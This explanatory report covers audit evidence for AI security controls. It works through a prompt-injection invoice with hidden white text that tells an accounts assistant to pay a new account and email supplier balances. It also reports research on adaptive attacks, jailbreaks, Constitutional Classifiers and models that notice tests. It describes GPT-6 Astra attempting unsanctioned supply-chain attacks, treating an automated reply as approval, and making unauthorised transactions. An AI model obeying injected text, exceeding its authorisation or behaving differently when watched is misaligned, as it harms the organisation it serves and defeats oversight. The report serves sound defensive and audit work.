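# Audit Evidence for AI Security Controls That Does Not Rely on Model Refusals

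## What counts as audit evidence, and where AI security controls sit

A security audit examines whether an organisation's safeguards, usually called controls, work. A control is a measure that should prevent, detect or limit a specified harm. It has an owner who answers for it, and the organisation makes a claim about it that a test could show to be false. For example, an auditor can test "The payment system blocks any transfer to a bank account outside the supplier file", but not "We take fraud seriously". The auditor gathers evidence for and against the claim, then reports a conclusion and the level of assurance behind it.

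A product built on a large language model contains ordinary software, which permits or blocks actions according to written rules, and the model itself, whose behaviour comes from training and varies with the wording of its input. When someone asks the product for something harmful and no harm follows, the model may have refused the request, or the surrounding software may have blocked the action. Evidence that the model refuses harmful requests can be poor evidence that the software would block the resulting actions, and vice versa.

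An imaginary company has an accounts assistant, a language model connected to the company's mailbox, records and bank. The assistant reads suppliers' invoices, looks up the matching company records, makes payments and sends email. A real auditor would want to know whether such an assistant could pay a thief, what would stop it, and how anyone could tell.

### The claim, the evidence and the conclusion

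Most of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines audit evidence in its standard *AS 1105* as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion, whether it supports or contradicts management. Under guidance from the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), missing information can also be evidence, for instance when management declines to give a written statement the auditor requested.

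Applying these ideas to an AI system is an analogy, and no rule in AS 1105 obliges anyone to audit an accounts assistant this way. The standard governs audits of financial statements, and its requirements do not mention language models. The board amended it in 2024 to deal with software that analyses electronic data. According to the US securities regulator's notice of the changes, SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the amendments do not address matters specific to other technology used in audits, such as artificial intelligence.

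The analogy still holds fairly well, because evidence supports a claim in the same way whether or not the claim is about money. It is weakest when an attacker is involved, because attackers, unlike accounting errors, can reword a failed attempt and try again. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), which covers audits of a company's internal control over financial reporting, addresses a related problem, warning that controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against honest error.

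An audit can provide "reasonable assurance" but never a guarantee. AUASB describes reasonable assurance as the point at which the auditor has enough good evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. Security assessors use plainer verdicts. In *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the assessor finds each requirement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second verdict can mean that the assessor found a problem or only that they could not get enough information to decide. Financial auditors treat missing access more severely. If a company restricts the scope of the work, PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or to state that there is no opinion. By that rule, a company that let its auditor chat with the accounts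 assistant but denied access to the payment software would get no opinion on the payment controls.

### Sufficiency, relevance and reliability

Auditors judge evidence by its quantity and quality. The PCAOB calls the quantity "sufficiency" and the quality "appropriateness," which it splits into relevance and reliability.

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk associated with the control and the quality of the evidence. A control that stops the accounts assistant from emptying a bank account needs more evidence than one that stops it from misfiling a receipt. Better evidence reduces the amount needed, but under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if a thousand chat transcripts are weak evidence of whether the payment software works, collecting another thousand will not help.

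An auditor can test every item, pick particular items, or draw a sample. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the whole population. This restriction matters in AI security because testers typically choose attacks they find interesting. If the assistant withstands forty such attacks, the auditor has evidence about only those forty. Software logs often make it practical to check every item. For example, a short program can compare every payment in a year with the approval that should have preceded it. AS 1105 lists automated procedures as one situation where examining every item may be appropriate.

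Relevance is the relationship between the evidence and the objective of the control under test. It depends on whether the procedure tests the control directly, when the auditor carries it out, and whether the information is detailed enough. It can also depend on the direction of the test, which AUASB illustrates with unpaid bills. An auditor who suspects that a company has invented debts can check each recorded debt. If the suspicion is that the company has left debts out, the auditor has to start from another source, such as later payments or unpaid invoices, because the missing debts won't be in the records. Similarly, for the accounts assistant, confirming that every entry in the log of approved payments has an approval cannot reveal a payment that bypassed the log. To find one, the auditor has to start with the bank's list of transfers and trace each transfer back to the log.

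The reliability of audit evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. The table pairs the PCAOB standard's general reliability ranking with examples from the accounts assistant.

| More reliable | Less reliable | Example: stronger against weaker |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source independent of the company | Sources inside the company only | The bank's statement of transfers, against the finance team's spreadsheet |
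| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly | A forbidden payment the auditor submits, against an engineer's account of a similar test |
| Original documents | Copies and conversions | Log entries in the system that wrote them, against a screenshot in a slide deck |
| Company information under effective controls | Company information without them | A log that developers cannot edit, against one that they can |

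These are generalisations, and they can conflict. AUASB notes that an independent source may be unreliable if it is not knowledgeable. An outside firm that spent a week typing questions into the accounts assistant is independent, but it may know very little about the payment software. When a third party supplies evidence with disclaimers, PCAOB also expects the auditor to work out how far the disclaimers weaken it.

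Most evidence about an AI product comes from the company that runs it, largely as logs and configuration files. AS 1105 permits such evidence if the auditor tests whether the information is accurate and complete, or tests the controls that keep it so, and judges whether it is precise enough for the purpose. A newer paragraph extends this to electronic information that the company received from outside and gave to the auditor, such as a usage log from the model's provider. The auditor should learn how the company received and handled the file, then test the file for changes or test the controls over its handling.

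The amendments apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. In PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the board said that it would not treat a lack of separate testing as a breach if the auditor concludes that a change that would make the information unreliable is no more than a remote possibility. A security auditor has less basis for that conclusion, because an intruder may have good reason to alter the records the auditor relies on.

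### Design, operation and time

A control can fail because it was poorly designed or because it did not run as specified, and auditors test for these separately. Design effectiveness means that the control would meet its aim if it ran as specified, and operating effectiveness means that it did run as specified throughout the audit period.

Suppose the company has a rule that holds any payment above $10,000 until a person approves it. The assistant receives an invoice for $30,000 and makes four payments of $7,500. The rule worked as written but did not stop the payments, which is a failure of design. The company then rewrites the rule to apply the limit to the total paid to each supplier in a day. During an outage, an engineer switches the new rule to "record only" and forgets to switch it back for nineteen days. This is a failure of operation, because the rule is well designed but is not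 holding payments. The PCAOB's AS 2201 defines both kinds of deficiency and treats a missing control as a deficiency in design.

Neither failure has necessarily cost anything yet. Perhaps no large invoice arrived during those nineteen days. Under AS 2201, the severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail and on how large the resulting misstatement could be, not on whether a misstatement has happened. Under the same standard, an auditor who has searched the accounts and found no errors cannot conclude from this that a control works. In the PCAOB's words, "the control must be tested directly".

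Under the standard, an auditor can call an individual control effective despite small deviations, because internal control offers reasonable rather than absolute assurance. This tolerance is probably less suitable for controls against attackers. A clerk who overlooks one approval in five hundred has made an isolated mistake, but an attacker can look for a gap that lets through one malicious request in five hundred and use it repeatedly.

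A test shows how a control behaved when the auditor tested it, so the period that the evidence covers matters. For an opinion on internal control as of a given date, the PCAOB requires evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period, which may be shorter than the financial year. To rely on a control when auditing the year's accounts, the auditor needs evidence for the entire period of reliance. SOC 2 reports, a common type of report on service companies' controls, cover either a single date or a period. An auditor who tests in September and reports as of December needs to do further work to cover the months between. How much depends on the control's risk, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the gap and the chance that something important has changed.

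Automated controls are not prone to human lapses such as fatigue or skipped steps, so AS 2201 lets an auditor test one once, establish a baseline, and carry the result into later years without repeating the specific tests. The auditor must verify that the control has not changed, and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective and continue to be tested. An automated control also depends on the accuracy of its data, such as the table of rates used to calculate interest or the supplier file that a rule compares with bank accounts. PCAOB also describes a control whose designer assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. That control stops being effective when credits begin to appear, even if the program has not changed.

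A payment rule in ordinary code suits this approach well. A learned filter, a separate model trained to classify text and block some of it, suits it less well if its supplier retrains it every few weeks. The language model has the same problem whenever its provider changes the version.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST's guide to assessing security and privacy controls, *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), gives security assessors three methods for gathering evidence: examine, interview and test. Ross and Pillitteri derived their procedures from this guide. NIST's glossary entry for *examine* defines it as checking, inspecting, reviewing, observing, studying or analysing something. Interviewing means holding discussions with individuals or groups. The glossary entry for *Test* defines it as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

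The methods apply to different objects, which Ross and Pillitteri list as specifications (plans, policies and designs), mechanisms (the hardware and software safeguards), activities and individuals. One of their examples concerns privileged accounts, which have powers that ordinary users lack. The assessor can examine the access policy, the system's own list of privileged accounts, its configuration settings and its audit records. The assessor can also interview system administrators and the people who decide who gets which powers, and test the mechanism that enforces the limits on those powers.

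To examine the accounts assistant's controls, an auditor would read the payment rules and the settings on the live system. Interviewing the engineer who maintains them would help the auditor find out where the settings are stored, who can change them and what happened in March. To test the controls, the auditor would send the payment software a request it should block. NIST describes how far to take each method in terms of depth, meaning the rigour of the assessment, and coverage, meaning its scope.

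The PCAOB has a similar list for financial auditors and ranks the procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control. Observation covers only the moment when the auditor is watching, and people may behave differently when watched.

Inquiry is the weakest method because it yields what a person believes about a control. The engineer may honestly describe the payment rule in detail as she configured it in January, without knowing that a colleague changed it in March. Her answer would be the same whether or not the control was running. PCAOB therefore states that inquiry of company staff alone is not enough to support a conclusion about a control's effectiveness, and AUASB takes the same position on operating effectiveness. NIST's wording also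 suggests that inquiry is weaker, since it defines interviews as a method that may "lead to the location of evidence" but uses "obtain evidence" when defining examination. This is limited support, because Ross and Pillitteri describe all the methods together as ways to obtain evidence. Under an exception in AS 2201, inquiry alone might be enough if the risk is low and the auditor has already tested the control and only needs to cover the remaining weeks.

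Some written records are hardly better than inquiry. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) warns auditors that a sign-off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. The auditor also needs to know what steps the reviewer took and how the reviewer resolved any differences. This warning applies to the many AI products that rely on human approval before a risky action. If the log shows that a clerk approved three hundred held payments in one hour, she is unlikely to have compared each bank account with the supplier file.

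An auditor could also ask the assistant about its own permissions, such as whether it can pay an unknown account, but the reply would not qualify even as inquiry, which AS 1105 describes as seeking information from knowledgeable persons. The permissions are set in other software, and the model may not have accurate information about them.

### One malicious invoice, layer by layer

Financial auditors often begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow a single transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the accounts. At each important point, they look for missing or badly designed controls. An auditor can trace an attack on the accounts assistant in the same way.

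The company buys paper from a supplier called Harlow. An attacker emails a PDF that resembles Harlow's monthly invoice, for $4,180. Below the total, in white type on a white background, the attacker has written that Harlow has changed banks and that the assistant should pay the new account, then email the full list of supplier balances to an outside address. This is prompt injection, text in a prompt or document that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It can work because the model receives the company's instructions and the invoice together as text, and has no reliable way to distinguish its operator's commands from those a stranger typed into a document.

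The invoice first passes through the input layer, the controls on what reaches the model. Software extracts the text, including the white text, and a filter scans it for passages that look like instructions. An access check limits which records the assistant can fetch while it handles this invoice. A strict check returns Harlow's record but not the list of everyone's balances. Suppose the filter misses the white text and the access check is too loose, so both the white text and the balances reach the model.

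The model now processes all of it and may respond with a refusal, meaning that its training or instructions lead it not to do what the text asks. It may instead propose the payment and the email. The proposal is structured text that names a tool, a payee, an account number and an amount, and no money moves until other software carries it out.

That software belongs to the action layer, the controls on what the model can cause. Here the company has a tool-call gate, a program outside the model that applies written rules to allow or block each proposed action. The gate compares the account number in the proposed payment with the one in Harlow's supplier record. They differ, so it blocks the payment and writes an entry in its log. The invoice's story about a change of bank has no effect because the gate checks only the account number.

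The output layer, which controls what leaves the system, checks the email. A recipient limit allows mail only to the company's staff and to addresses in the supplier file, and the attacker's address is in neither group. Sending an email is also an action, so the output and action layers overlap slightly here. One workable division puts the assistant's permission to send mail in the action layer and the rules about recipients and contents in the output layer.

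| Part of the system | Effect on the Harlow invoice | Where its settings are | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter and access check | Flags suspect text; limits which records the model receives | Filter threshold; access list in the records system | Filter results; list of records fetched |
| Model | Refuses, or proposes the payment and the email | The developer's training; the company's written instructions | Transcript of text in and text out |
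| Tool-call gate | Blocks payment to an account that differs from Harlow's | Rule file; supplier file | An allow or block entry for each proposal |
| Recipient limit | Blocks mail to the outside address | List of allowed recipients | Mail log |

Refusal appears in only one row. It has no rule file that an auditor could read, and its record is a transcript. Each of the other controls is a separate component with its own settings and log, so each can break or improve without affecting the others. For example, the company could replace the model without altering the gate. If an engineer switched off the gate, nothing in the assistant's conversation would look different.

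If the auditor sends the Harlow invoice through the system and the model refuses, no payment request reaches the gate and the gate's log stays empty. The auditor would see the same refusal and the same empty log if the gate had been switched off since March. Money leaves the company only when the model complies and the gate fails, so an unpaid invoice doesn't show that the gate works.

The auditor can test the gate without the model by using a direct control test, which submits the forbidden item straight to the control. The result then doesn't depend on whether the model attempts anything. The auditor writes a payment request by hand, with Harlow's name and the attacker's account number, sends it to the gate, and checks both the response and the log. The auditor also sends a request with Harlow's real account number, which should go through, because a gate that blocked every payment would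 also have stopped the first request.

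## A refusal test offered as proof of security

Suppose the company offers the auditor a test result instead of access to its payment software. Its staff sent the accounts assistant 1,000 invoices, each written to make the assistant pay a thief, and the bank's statement shows no payment to a wrong account. The company concludes that its payment controls work.

The bank's statement is good evidence that no money went to the wrong place during the test. It supports the company's conclusion only if the payment controls stopped the payments. Using it as a basis for a forecast also requires that real thieves will behave like the company's testers.

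### What 1,000 clean trials can prove

A test without failures cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates. Suppose the assistant makes a bad payment on a fraction p of malicious invoices, and each trial is independent of the others. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An assistant that fails on one malicious invoice in 100 would almost never pass 1,000 trials in a row. One that fails on one in 1,000 would do so about 37% of the time, so passing all 1,000 trials does not rule out that rate.

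Statisticians usually put the cut-off at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. For n = 1,000 the bound is about 0.3%. (For large n, 3/n is a close approximation.)

That figure measures the whole assistant, but the company's claim was about its payment controls. The transcripts show that the model refused 990 of the invoices, so only ten payment requests reached the tool-call gate. The gate blocked all ten, but with so few requests the upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%.

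| Invoices the model refused, out of 1,000 | Requests that reached the gate, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the gate's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 900 | 100 | 3% |
| 990 | 10 | 26% |
| 999 | 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100%, meaning no evidence |

The 0.3% bound for the assistant and the 26% bound for the gate come from the same test and do not conflict. A gate that let through one bad payment in four would still block ten in a row about 6% of the time. Because the model passes on only 1% of the malicious invoices, the assistant would then pay 0.25% of them, which is within its bound. If the company switched to a cheaper model that proposed half of the malicious payments, the assistant would pay one malicious invoice in eight with the same gate.

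The auditor therefore learns less about the gate when the model refuses more reliably. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the company would need to send about 100,000 invoices for 1,000 requests to reach the gate. A direct control test needs only the 1,000 forbidden requests. If the gate blocks all of them, the bound on its failure rate is back to 0.3%, whichever model the company uses.

The cybersecurity publication SC World argues in an advisory on AI security assessments that a company can show that a model behaves safely without proving that the system is secure. The advisory describes four common faults in testing. Companies attack the prompt without checking whether the document store enforces its access limits. They test at launch but not after changes. They organize their reports by type of attack, so readers cannot tell which controls they tested. And they test how the model responds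 instead of what the system permits. To fix the last fault, SC World proposes simulating a model that cooperates with the attacker, then confirming that the controls still block the action. The advisory relies on examples rather than measurements, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion.

Its point about document stores applies to the Harlow invoice, where a loose access check let the supplier balances reach the model. Even if the model then refuses to email them, the list of fetched records shows that a control failed. The auditor would test the access check by using the assistant's own credentials to request records unrelated to the invoice. The records system should reject the request before any text from those records reaches the model.

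Both bounds assume that the trials are independent and representative, and the company's trials are probably neither. Testers often produce 1,000 invoices by changing the names and amounts in a small number of templates. If the test used 20 templates, and invoices from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, and the bound for the whole assistant is about 14%. The trials are probably not representative because nobody has a list of next year's attacks to sample from. The PCAOB's rule against projecting from hand-picked items to a whole population applies here.

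A direct test of the gate has a related weakness. A rule in ordinary code treats all unknown account numbers alike, so a thousand near-identical requests amount to one trial. The auditor learns more by testing different kinds of request, such as an unknown account, an account that belongs to another supplier, a large payment split into small ones, and a negative amount. For a fixed rule, the kinds of request tested probably matter more than the 0.3%.

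### Retries

The 0.3% is a rate per invoice, and a thief can send more than one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At the company's own bound of 0.3%, the chance of at least one bad payment is about 26% in 100 attempts and about 95% in 1,000.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to them. If the company blocks a sender after three suspicious invoices, the thief has to start again from a new address, and the auditor can test that control separately. Assuming independence can also understate the danger. An average success rate of 1% may mean that one kind of invoice in a hundred works every time, so a thief who finds that kind can keep using it.

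For this reason, a success rate means little unless it comes with a number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports rates for both single queries and repeated attempts. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection through third-party content, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual queries. Gray Swan, a firm that builds attack tests for AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so neither figure can be calculated from the other. But if every attempt in the Gray Swan test had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt, which could be advertised as 99.4% resistance.

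OpenAI uses a stricter measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts users write to get around a model's refusal training. If an attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. An auditor could ask the accounts company to report its invoice test in the same way, stating how many attempts each attacker had.

### Attacks revised against the defence

Retrying the same invoice is a crude attack. A thief can also revise the invoice in response to the defence, which is called an adaptive attack. A fixed list of test invoices contains no adaptive attacks.

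*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, generally followed each defence's original test procedure but adapted their attacks to the defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that change the prompt to keep the model focused on its user's request, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The researchers also ran a public competition in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against one of these two defences and 178 against the other.

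Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all. Their 90% figure therefore does not estimate how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. They also warn against comparing the defences, since the test procedures differed. The study does show that a defence can fail almost completely against a determined attacker even when only 1% of attacks from a fixed list succeed.

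*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller gap on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks with built-in attacks. It compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks did much worse than the average suggests, with adaptive success rates of up to 50%. The size of the gap evidently depends on the defence, the model and the effort behind the attack, so an auditor cannot correct a fixed-attack result with a standard adjustment.

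Newer models resist the old lists of attacks much better, which makes those lists less informative. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks that people devised in a Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time when reused against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team then built 100 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools to carry out a user's request while an automated attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. The attacker succeeded reliably. For the Gemini models, the researchers had disabled the protections outside the model, so those results apply to the models alone.

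Kurakin and colleagues usually made the attacker's unrelated action harmless, because a model can refuse an obviously criminal action without noticing that the instruction came from a stranger. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the assistant log someone's vital signs. In the invoice test, if all 1,000 of the company's invoices demand payment to a suspicious offshore account, the refusals may show only that the model recognises a crude fraud. An invoice with a routine notice about updated bank details would be a harder test.

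The same study found that every model's resistance fell considerably as the attacker became more capable. A refusal rate can therefore go out of date when better attacking software becomes available, even if nothing changes at the company. The gate's account check is less exposed to this, because the attacker would have to find a mistake in the rule or get a false account into the supplier file.

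### Which safeguards were switched on

Other controls were probably running during the invoice test. If the input filter removed the white text from 600 of the invoices, the model never saw the attack in those trials, and counting them as refusals would overstate how often it refused. A clean result with every control switched on describes the assistant as customers use it, but doesn't show how well any one layer works. The company can isolate a layer by switching some controls off, but it is then testing a system that nobody uses. Either test can be useful if the company records which one it ran.

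The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately removed a layer in its September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking exercises that each named the machines the model was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers tested whether Astra would go outside the exercise and plant malicious code in someone else's open-source software, which is called a supply-chain attack. Other language models simulated the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real system.

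OpenAI normally runs Astra with cyber classifiers, which are filters trained to block such activity. AISI turned them off to observe the model's own behaviour. The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns per run. Astra got as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs. The figure was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which the team tested on a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ran out of budget before the model finished, so Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds for their scenarios.

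The team took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked such attacks in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The 29% was measured without the classifiers, so it should not be quoted as the rate for a product built on Astra. Souly and colleagues think it likely that the classifiers would have blocked much of the behaviour, but their test could not measure how much. OpenAI designed the classifiers for this purpose, but that does not show that they reduce the rate to zero, and only a test of the classifiers can show how much they block. An auditor can conclude from AISI's result that the model may attempt such actions, and that the layers around it will then have to work. The researchers draw much the same conclusion about isolation and monitoring.

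In the ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was automated. If the accounts assistant asks a clerk before it pays a new account, that is model behaviour, and it becomes a control only when software holds the payment until an authorised person approves it.

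Test conditions can vary even within a single document. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its system card on the main model without its production safeguards, and cautions that the section "only measures one layer of robustness". The Gray Swan result comes from a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. A summary that presented both results without mentioning this difference would mislead readers.

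Testers also cannot always be sure that they have created the conditions they intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. AISI knew all of this beforehand, but an error in the router's settings also gave the models an easier starting position than it had planned. An auditor of the accounts assistant should therefore take the test settings from the systems rather than from the test plan.

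### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. An invoice test can easily contain clues, such as a mailbox with no other mail or a supplier called Test Supplier 14. If these clues make the model more cautious, it will refuse more often in the test than in real use.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined Astra before its release and checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it was aware of being evaluated. In the results OpenAI published, Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the lower of those settings. Because Apollo had three days for the work and the rates of awareness were high, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial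 evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

Such counts include only awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true share could be higher.

OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them in simulation. Astra showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol in 2.8%. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so expressed awareness does not seem to account for Astra's better record on these tasks. Tests built from real past work, like this one, also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented tests do.

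Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Souly and colleagues report that Astra sometimes gave the simulated setting as its reason for attacking, so their 29% may overstate what it would do to real targets. They still find the behaviour concerning, partly because the model could not reliably judge what was real. In one case it decided that a string was fake because it thought the string had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. A model that mistook a real bank for a simulated one could do real damage.

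Researchers outside the companies have similar reservations about testing in general. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. Evaluators also have limited time. SecureBio, which assesses models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra, although 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators.

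A direct control test avoids this problem because a rule that compares account numbers cannot detect a test. The result can still mislead, however, because companies often run tests on a copy of their software, and the copy's settings may differ from the live system's. To check for this, the auditor can compare the two rule files, or submit a few forbidden requests to the live gate with someone ready to cancel any payment that goes through.

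### New versions and new instructions

A refusal rate applies only to the model version and instructions that were tested. OpenAI ran its recent models through simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and Astra did so in 6.8%. After OpenAI added a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, Sol's rate fell to 7.4% and Astra's to 4.3%. The tests were deliberately hard, so these rates do not predict what happens in normal use, but they show that a company could multiply its rate of unauthorised transactions by going back to an older model or deleting a few paragraphs of instructions.

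An improvement on one test may not carry over to another, even when the two seem to measure the same thing. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a vulnerable service nearby that was not an authorised target. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI's exercises also tempted the models to leave their assigned targets, but Astra did worse than Sol on them, at 29% against 6%. Both organisations ran their tests with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

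For the auditor, refusal evidence therefore expires whenever the model changes, including when the provider changes it. SC World recommends retesting only the affected controls whenever the configuration changes, including when the company connects a new document store or tool. Under that approach, a new model would require a new refusal test, but last month's direct test of the gate could remain valid if the gate's rules, its data and the route to it had not changed.

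### What refusal results are good for

Refusal tests measure how often the other controls have to work, which a gate test cannot. Suppose thieves send the company 5,000 malicious invoices a year, and the gate allows one forbidden payment in 1,000. If the model requests payment for 1% of the invoices, 50 requests reach the gate, and the company can expect one bad payment about every 20 years. If the model requests payment for half of them, 2,500 requests reach the gate, and the company can expect two or three bad payments a year. The refusal rate also affects how carefully the clerk can review held payments, because she can give each request much more attention when there are 50 than when there are 2,500.

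Multiplying the two rates assumes that the model and the gate fail independently, which may not be true. An invoice that uses Harlow's real account number but doubles the price of the paper looks normal to the model and also passes the account check. The refusal rate helps estimate the risk from attacks that the gate can catch, but not from attacks that both layers miss.

Repeating a refusal test is also a good way to notice that something has got worse. If the model refused 990 of the 1,000 invoices in March and refuses 940 of the same invoices in June, the fall is far too large to be chance. For this purpose, it matters little that the list is fixed or that a clever attacker could beat it. OpenAI, for the same reason, retests its models against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. If every recent model scores close to 100% on a list, the list can no longer show which of them is better,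 but it would still show a sharp decline.

The security organisation OWASP includes this kind of testing in its verification standard for AI systems. Under the chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, assessors verify that the developer keeps a suite of red-team prompts (prompts written to provoke bad behaviour) under version control and runs it on every model update or release. This is a level 1 requirement, and an automatic check for regressions is added at level 2. Checks for evaluation awareness and the use of adaptive attacks appear only at level 3, the highest the chapter uses. A company could therefore meet level 1 with a fixed list of prompts, so an auditor relying on the result should find out which level it covers.

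Model evaluations are also still some of the best evidence available about the models themselves, Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR. Mallen has reservations about them, but thinks they provide fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue goals that extend far beyond the task at hand. Inspecting a payment rule could not support that kind of conclusion.

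Finally, sometimes the company's claim is about refusal itself. If it tells customers that the assistant declines to draft threatening letters to late payers, the auditor has to request such letters and check the replies. The auditor also has to test the model's replies when the text itself is the harm. If a public chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the damage is done once the user has read the reply, and there is no later action for a gate to block. In both cases the model's behaviour is directly relevant evidence, though the auditor still needs to allow for retries, adaptive attacks and version changes. The main additional layer to test is a learned filter that checks prompts and replies.

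## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: evidence for filters on prompts and replies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses learned filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop its chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has published test results for two generations of these filters, including human attacks, false alarms and the extra computing they require, so an auditor can check what each kind of test establishes.

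The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers has two filters. The input-layer filter reads each prompt before the model answers. The output-layer filter reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

### Training filters from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote prompts on each subject and replies to them. The researchers created more examples by translating these, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless conversations from contractors so that the filters would learn what ordinary use looks like.

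They trained two further language models on this material. The prompt filter scores how likely the whole prompt is to be harmful, and the system blocks the prompt if the score passes a threshold. The reply filter gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. When a score passes the threshold, the system stops the reply, but it cannot take back text the user has already seen.

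A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it deliberately sets its filters to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, than for any earlier launch. For an auditor, the same filter at two thresholds is therefore two different controls.

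### What counted as a break

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults. They invited 405 people from 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times. From usage logs and participants' own reports, the researchers estimated 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

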